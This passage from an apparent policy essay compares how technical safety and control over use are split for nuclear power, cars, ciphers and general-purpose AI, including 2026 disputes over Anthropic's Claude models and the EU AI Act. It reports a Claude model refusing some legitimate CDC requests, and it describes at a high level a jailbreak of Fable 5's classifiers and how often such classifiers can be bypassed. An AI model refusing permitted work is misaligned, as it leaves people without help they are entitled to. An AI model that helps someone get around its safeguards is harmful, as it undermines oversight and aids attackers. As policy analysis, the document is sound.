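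Vaynman and Volpe left out ciphers because their data cover only weapons and the systems that deliver them. They expected most of the technologies they excluded to be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. They also thought governments had little to gain from limiting these technologies by treaty, so a lack of treaties on ciphers would be poor evidence for their theory.

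### The five conditions compared

The table applies the five conditions to the histories of nuclear power, cars and ciphers. It covers only cars with human drivers, because driverless cars changed several of the answers.

| Field | Control point | Uses that outsiders can tell apart | Identifiable users | Safety goal that does not depend on purpose | Capable body governing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
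| **Nuclear power** | Yes for fuel and large plants; weak for small centrifuge plants | Usually only with inspectors inside | Yes: governments and licensed companies | Mostly, though some fuel choices affect both accidents and weapons | Yes for declared material, while the government cooperates |
| **Cars with human drivers** | Yes: registration, licenses and public roads | Yes for speeding, partly for drunk driving, no for the purpose of a trip | Usually, through plates and licenses | Yes | Yes, though enforcement is uneven |
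| **Ciphers** | Weak, since anyone can copy a published cipher | No | Often not | Yes, unless the design must let the government in | Over domestic companies, but not over foreign ones or people who write their own software |

Cars come closest to meeting all five conditions. Ciphers clearly meet only the condition about the safety goal, since a cipher should resist attack whoever uses it. That helps explain why cryptographers from many countries could agree on how to judge the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard.

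Technical safety can be separated from control over use only if the safety goal doesn't depend on purpose and the rule about use doesn't interfere with that goal. The export limit on key length did interfere, because it made ciphers easier to break, whereas a speed limit doesn't make a car any less safe.

### Centrifuges and the loss of a control point

The Acheson-Lilienthal report was written in the expectation that bomb material would come from enormous plants. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, who compared one such plant with a centrifuge plant. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014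 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

The main reason is that a centrifuge separates much more at each step. Operators connect machines in a series of stages, and each stage raises the proportion of uranium-235 a little. In an ideal arrangement the number of stages is about:

Stages = 2 ln(R_product ÷ R_feed) ÷ ln α

R is the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest of the uranium, and α, the separation factor, is R in a stage's product divided by R in its waste. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 raises R from about 0.0072 to 9. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in Physics Today (2008), α is at most 1.004 for gaseous diffusion and between 1.2 and 1.5 for typical centrifuges. The formula gives about 3,600 stages for diffusion and 35 for the best of those centrifuges.

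A centrifuge plant is also hard to detect from outside. It uses about 160 watts per square meter, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. That is roughly as much as a restaurant uses, so the plant doesn't stand out in heat images. Most of its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so little gas leaks out. Inspectors also have less time even at a declared plant, because its operators could start converting it from reactor fuel to weapons uranium within days. A plant built to fuel one large reactor could make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

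Nonproliferation does not seem to depend mainly on keeping enrichment scarce. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any country can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, but that most countries with centrifuge programs, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of weapons. He thinks they valued their economic and political ties more than weapons, and he wants governments to focus on the reasons states seek them.

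That is good evidence that a state's motives can matter more than a control point, but it doesn't show that controls are useless. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. That estimate includes the cost of learning how to do it, which may explain much of why it is so much higher than Kemp's $20 million for a plant. Acton also credits nuclear safeguards with helping to keep weapons from spreading as fast as nuclear technology. Countries that stopped short of building weapons may have done so partly because they expected inspectors to catch them.

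Governments may also be able to move a control point, for example from centrifuges to the plants that make the uranium hexafluoride gas that centrifuges need. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking for these plants because their pipes operate above atmospheric pressure and leak more than those in centrifuge plants. Kemp estimated that a small secret plant might release about 10 grams a day, which a sensitive enough test might detect 200 to 300 kilometers away. But Kemp took the leak rate from a single American plant of the 1960s and could not identify a laboratory method that was certain to work.

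### Other cases that do not fit

Strong encryption spread to ordinary phones and browsers after 2000 with little control over who used it. Officials had warned that criminals would defeat wiretaps, and many now do, but policing did not collapse. Investigators had lost control over the cipher, but they could often still get evidence from phones and service providers by hacking devices, collecting metadata and obtaining files that companies could decrypt.

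How much strong encryption has hindered police is uncertain, because nobody can count the investigations that never began. Experience since 2000 shows that police can work without controlling ciphers, though strong encryption may still hinder them considerably.

Governments can let inspectors into nuclear plants, so outsiders don't always need to tell uses apart from a distance. Identifying the user isn't enough to control use. The operator of India's CIRUS reactor was known, but no inspector had authority over its plutonium.

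A body can also have the expertise and authority to govern use without doing so. Acton writes that the US executive branch ignored the risk of proliferation from laser enrichment. The company's own assessment was reportedly seven pages long, three of them biographies of its authors.

Separation can even keep an institution from acting on what it learns. The IAEA works on both nuclear safeguards and nuclear security, but according to Acton, its inspectors cannot officially report weak security they notice during a safeguards visit. This would include a poorly guarded storeroom they found while counting plutonium. Governments may admit inspectors more readily under this restriction, but it could also help thieves.

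### Three outcomes

A separation is stable when engineers and the institutions governing use divide the work in the same way for decades, and rules about use mostly stay out of the design. Brake standards and speed limits are the clearest example. Reactor safety and nuclear safeguards are less fully separated, because inspectors need places to put cameras and some fuel choices affect both safety and safeguards.

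When governments can't watch users closely enough, they tend to control use through design rules. Examples include alcohol detectors in cars, low-enriched fuel for research reactors and the Clipper chip. These rules work through the manufacturer. This suits cars because a single standard can cover every new one, but owners can disconnect a device or persuade Congress to ban the requirement, as they did with the seat belt interlock. Clipper failed partly because buyers could use other encryption. Research reactors had fewer alternatives, and governments paid for many of the conversions to low-enriched fuel.

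A government can also abandon use control, as the United States largely did for retail encryption in 2000. It can still punish what people do with the technology, since fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal encrypts the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, where governments could try to limit behavior instead of possession. But governments can then respond only after the damage is done, which may be acceptable for a stolen credit card number but would be a poor way to deal with nuclear weapons.

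Abandoning controls on use can be good for technical safety, as it was for the Advanced Encryption Standard. It can also be the best policy overall, if the controls do more harm than they prevent.

One technology can have all three outcomes at once. American law keeps speed limits separate from brake standards, requires interlocks in the cars of some convicted drivers, and places almost no limits on why people drive.

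### How little three fields can prove

A pattern across three fields could easily be a coincidence. Suppose separation worked for cars and declared nuclear material but failed for ciphers. If coin tosses decided every yes or no in the table, any one column would match those results one time in eight, and at least one of five columns would match about 49 percent of the time (1 − (7/8)⁵). Choosing the columns after learning the results, as here, makes a match even more likely.

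The fields also differ in ways that the table leaves out. *Concluding Observations*, Harris's comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, argues that governments rarely accept limits on their own use of a technology unless the stakes are high, and that so far the risk to human life has mattered most. Nuclear technology also began as a government weapons program, so states controlled it from the start. Either the risk to life or this early state control might explain the inspections as well as the scarcity of uranium does.

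Success means something different in each field. Americans accept traffic laws under which tens of thousands of people die each year, while the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium would be a disaster for nuclear safeguards. Weak enforcement may be good enough when each failure is small. Users' interests also differ. Most drivers want other drivers to obey the rules, but many people who buy encryption want to keep governments out.

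Comparisons within a field are more informative because fewer things differ between the cases. Human drivers and Waymo's software use the same streets under the same traffic laws, but engineers had to build those laws only into the software. This supports the condition about the safety goal. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors were equipped to check what the government had declared but not what it had hidden. This supports the condition about a capable body, though a government that hides a program also chooses to hide the part inspectors would find hardest to see.

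## Two disputes of 2026 over who controls the use of an AI model

In 2026 the US government clashed twice with Anthropic over the use of its Claude models. In February the Pentagon objected that the company's limits on military use were too strict. In June the Commerce Department restricted two new models because it thought people could get around the company's limits too easily.

### One model sold as two products

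On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organizations, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Fable had strong model safeguards, and Mythos had fewer. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop an AI model from helping with harmful tasks. Fable's most important safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the answer if the request looks like harmful cybersecurity work. A classifier can't determine why someone wants to find a flaw in a program, and the program's owner may send the same request as someone planning to break into it. Anthropic therefore set Fable's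 classifiers to block ambiguous requests, along with many that were probably harmless.

Fable's model safeguards were thus a form of use governance, because they determined what the public could do with a model whose full abilities the company reserved for vetted users. Anyone who bypassed the safeguards might gain some of those abilities without being vetted.

Anthropic had not promised that this was impossible. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal jailbreak," a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the company thought someone eventually would. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study such attacks.

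### The order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the Fable model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from using both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

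The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the report. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and it had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes this account, in which the technique could make a cyber weapon work and officials reluctantly used export control as a last resort. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness," according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The administration also worried that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the most advanced models.

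Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The company said that if the government applied this standard to everyone, developers could hardly release any new models.

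If Anthropic's tests are right, shutting off Fable did little to hinder an attacker who wanted to do what the Amazon report described. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, which officials had reason to worry about, and they came from a company with a great deal of money at stake. On the claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily.

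Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word." *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to allow exports of advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using an American model.

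### The new classifier and the end of the order

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the behavior it described. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

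A classifier that blocks 99 percent of attempts can still leave a determined attacker with good odds. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures would give the company more chances to detect the attacker through its monitoring. The 99 percent figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. How much a successful attacker gains therefore matters at least as much as how often the classifier works.

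The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

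The government restricted who could use a model because of a technical finding and lifted the restriction after a technical fix, though it also wanted promises about future conduct. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer model safeguards, probably because the government could approve its users one organization at a time. Nobody vets Fable's users, so officials had to rely on the classifier.

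The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

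By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A shared scale would make such claims easier to check, but the companies writing this one have a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because their own products will be scored on it.

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was the first known use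 of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). It is an open question whether someone who sends Fable a request and reads the reply has received any technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on servers the user can't reach. In 2016 the Commerce Department said potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

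The government's best reply is that a model's abilities can be copied through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. The essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover the code programmers wrote from the version a computer runs, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreign national the runnable version as a deemed export. The analogy is persuasive as a reading of the rules but weaker as a description of the risk, because Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories copied abilities from its models through distillation.

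Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case for at least some of what it ordered. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could cover an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. On this theory, the government would have a reason to block dangerous answers, but to bar foreigners from the model altogether, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers reliably.

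Other evidence suggests that the law did not clearly cover remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia.

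No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Legion LegalTech dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But the government didn't need to stop anything at a border, because Anthropic could cut off every user within hours. Separating the users the order covered from those it didn't was much harder. The order also didn't cover competing products. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar abilities, remained available, giving OpenAI an advantage, and that the order deprived American defenders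 of a useful tool. The article overlooks that OpenAI later agreed to a government request to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, initially to vetted partners.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic made a version for them called Claude Gov. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its terms allowed the military to use it for purposes such as intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

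These limits existed only in the contract. Claude Gov ran on systems where Anthropic could not see what users typed or block an answer, so the company had much less control over the military's use than over an ordinary Fable customer's.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk," a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

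Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

The government argues that elected officials and the commanders under them, unlike a software company, answer to the public for military decisions. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do, so in the government's view a supplier that adds its own prohibitions overrules them or, as Hegseth put it, holds "veto power" over the armed forces.

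The government also said it could not depend on such a supplier in a crisis. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if the military called to ask for them in real time. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use and suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

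Anthropic said that its testing showed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address," and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

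The argument about autonomous weapons mostly concerns technical safety. A manufacturer usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but the argument should no longer apply once tests show that the model is reliable enough. The argument about surveillance mostly concerns control over use, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective without making it more acceptable. The government's objection is stronger here, since nobody elected Anthropic to fill gaps in privacy law.

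But that is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. It doesn't justify Hegseth's announcement, which would have made contractors choose between the military and Anthropic even for civilian work. The government's lawyers later retreated from it, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

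### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. The statute at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, a 2018 law on government purchasing, covers manipulation of a product by "any person." Congress requires challenges under that law to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington.

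The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. It also found no evidence of a sabotage risk. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

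The Pentagon's conduct also undercut its claim to fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber." The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it found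 that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage, so Henderson read it as covering deliberate subversion by deceit, which does not describe a company that states its limits openly in a contract. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

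The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. Katsas was right that a fixed copy of a model offers limited reassurance, because the military will soon want a newer one and the developer decides what that one will refuse to do. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, and if this alone counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the label to any developer whose model safeguards or contract terms it disliked. Henderson's narrower reading avoids that result and would still let the Pentagon decline to buy Claude.

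On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a prediction. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

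### Limits that were too weak and limits that were too strict

| | Export order | Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Government's complaint** | People could get around Anthropic's limits | Anthropic's limits ruled out lawful uses |
| **How Anthropic limited use** | Mainly through software | Through a contract it could not enforce technically |
| **Law the government used** | Export control | Rules on supply-chain risk |
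| **Result** | Lifted after 18 days | Still in court |

The government's two positions would be compatible if it wanted the final say over use in both cases, or if it was punishing a company it disliked. Hegseth treated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government left comparable models alone, which suggests punishment. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it lifted the export order fairly quickly. The California court found retaliation in the Pentagon's case, but no court has examined the motive for the export order.

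In both disputes, Anthropic was already setting rules for how its models could be used when the government stepped in, and the government relied on laws written for other problems. Neither export law nor procurement law specified in advance how strong the company's model safeguards had to be or which uses it could refuse. Anthropic doesn't object to public control in principle. Days before the export order, Amodei had called for giving the government the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favoritism.

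Such a law would still leave engineers with decisions about who is asking and why. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to allow those requests. Refusing might have been right if a stranger had sent them, so engineers could not tell whether the model was behaving correctly without knowing who was using it.

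A developer's power over how its model is used depends heavily on who runs the model. The June shutdown affected Fable, which ran on servers where Anthropic and its cloud partners could cut off access. Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach, so the shutdown doesn't bear out the Pentagon's fear that the company could turn Claude off during an operation.

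## Whether general-purpose AI can be divided the same way

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and go into many products, so it is even more general than a car. Unlike with cars and ciphers, developers can train a model to refuse a request. A cipher, for example, encrypts any message, whatever it contains. AI developers already use this ability to build rules about use into the product itself. How much of that work they could leave to other institutions depends on the same five conditions that mattered for the older technologies.

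### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Engineers could write a braking standard without knowing where drivers were going. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can protect an AI model against misuse without knowing how it is being used. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email itself may mention only an urgent deadline at work. The model never receives the web page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

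Better training would not solve this, since the attacker never has to break the model's rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defenses where attacks arrive, such as email scanners, and would test models mainly to get early warning of new kinds of attack.

Their argument is mostly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They allow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever someone does with it. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew that exception because a model can't verify whether the person in the image consented. But they accept that a developer may sensibly refuse to generate any such images, because honest users lose little. Since December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that generate either kind of material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

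The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a model property. Some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding product or the place where people use it, so O'Keefe wants developers to choose case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some refusals, and O'Keefe does not claim that a model can be safe in every setting, so they differ mainly on how often the model is the right place to act. Acting there can avoid duplicated work. If a developer stops a model from repeating private data in its training set, the companies that build on the model don't each have to do it themselves.

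McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare two kinds of safety work in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. "Upstream" safety concerns a general model's abilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers assess these by testing the model and having experts attack it. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of studying a finished system in the setting where people will use it. Engineers list the hazards, trace which faults could cause them, and add backups so that no single fault is enough to cause one. The same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where maintenance workers are most at risk.

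McDermid and colleagues doubt that engineers can do the downstream work in advance for every possible use. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers might fit to each wheel, to one axle or in some other arrangement, and found analyzing all the possibilities harder than analyzing one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Traditional safety targets can be as strict as one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attacks on AI models' safeguards often succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. Anthropic's 2026 classifier stopped one reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it could still fail up to 10,000 times as often as that target allows. The two rates measure different things, since a successful attack on a model may do no harm. The amount of harm depends on the setting in which the model is used, and tests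 of the model don't include that setting.

### A request to find flaws in a program

Suppose someone, who might be the program's owner or a criminal, gives a model the code of a program and asks it to find security flaws. The probability that the sender is a criminal follows from Bayes' rule:

Odds after reading the request = odds before × (chance that a criminal would write it ÷ chance that an honest user would write it)

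If one sender in 1,000 is a criminal and both groups write identical requests, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds that a sender is a criminal stay at 1 to 999. A filter that reads only the text and blocks 90 percent of the criminals must also block 90 percent of the honest users. In this example, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the model by itself.

The company that hosts the model, however, can examine a user's requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify a malicious account afterward, from hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a criminal, and a user sends 100 requests, each only 1.1 times as likely to come from a criminal as from an honest user. If the requests were independent, the odds that this user is a criminal would rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and the probability would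 be about 93 percent. Real requests are related to one another, so the company would learn less than this, and it would already have answered all 100 requests.

O'Keefe's approach would divide the protections. A developer could train the model never to attack a live system without permission, have the product check that the user controls the code, and give vetted security teams fewer restrictions. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it sold one model as both Fable and Mythos.

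For McDermid and colleagues, the upstream question would be how good the model is at finding flaws. The downstream analysis would start from a particular customer, such as a hospital that used the model to check the software in its infusion pumps. The hospital would have to worry that the model might miss a flaw, or that a test might stop a pump while a patient was connected to it. Neither danger involves criminals, and the developer might never learn that the hospital was using the model this way.

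How much a model's refusal protects people depends on what other tools a criminal could use. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. That judgment is out of date for the strongest models, which now find and exploit flaws better than nearly all human experts. But comparing a model with the tools people already have is still a sound way to judge its risk. Anthropic relied on the same comparison when it showed that weaker models could find the software flaws in Amazon's report.

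With software flaws, outsiders therefore cannot tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, at least from a single request, so that condition is not met. The condition that someone can identify the user is partly met, since a hosting company knows the account but may not know the person behind it. The safety goal depends partly on the user. A model that wrongly reports a program to be free of flaws has failed anyone who asked, but whether it should reveal a real flaw depends on who is asking.

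### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to give these jobs to different organizations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes three roles, shown here for a hiring tool, which counts as "high-risk" because it affects people's access to work.

| Role | Example | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
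| **Model provider** | The company that trained the underlying model | Document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce its large-scale risks | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| **System provider** | The company that built the hiring tool | Manage risks, make the tool accurate and robust, and design it for human oversight | From December 2, 2027 |
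| **Deployer** | The employer using the tool | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it | From December 2, 2027 |

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI through an amending law that took effect in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk AI inside products that other safety laws already cover now has until August 2, 2028 to comply. These dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not delay the duties of model providers.

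Model providers will have had duties for more than two years before the main rules on high-risk uses begin. Some bans on particular uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. But in Europe, the division-of-labor argument still depends partly on rules that don't apply yet.

The act also gives model providers much of the responsibility for misuse. A general tool for finding software flaws is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the strictest rules for system providers and deployers would usually not cover it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse. The detailed measures are in a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models. It names four risks that providers must always assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological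 or nuclear weapons. Loss of control is a matter of technical safety, while the other three largely concern what people do with the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or withhold it.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of how the act traces responsibility from provider to deployer to overseer, but objects that the act's duties for frontier models still center on the model.

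Enforcement is split as well. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises both. The office can legally demand information, investigate and impose fines, but it had only about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them worked on enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues put its pay for senior technical jobs at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and far more at AI companies. With this staffing and pay, the office only partly meets the condition that a capable body governs use.

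### Agents and modified models

An AI agent carries out a series of actions toward a goal, often using other software, with little supervision. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for models and systems also cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

Agents are hard to fit into the act's roles because their risks depend on how companies combine the parts. A model provider can't foresee every tool and permission a customer will give an agent, and the customer may not know how the model fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody in such a supply chain fully understands how the system works. Gardhouse and Oueslati write in Tech Policy Press that the code of practice acknowledges harms that arise only when several agents interact, but gives no guidance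 on preventing them or on whether model providers are responsible.

Agents also make it harder to apply rules based on what a product is for. The act classifies many systems by their intended use, but a general agent can both schedule meetings and rank job applicants. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that people could easily use the system for high-risk purposes.

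A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then help by supplying documentation, details of known weaknesses and access for testing. This is a sensible fix to the division, because the new provider could hardly meet its duties without that help. But the original provider owes no help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. It can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, even if a customer adapts the system anyway.

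Modified models leave a larger gap. Under guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This spares small companies that adapt a model to their own field from a provider's obligations. But computing is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, because removing a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it.

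### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

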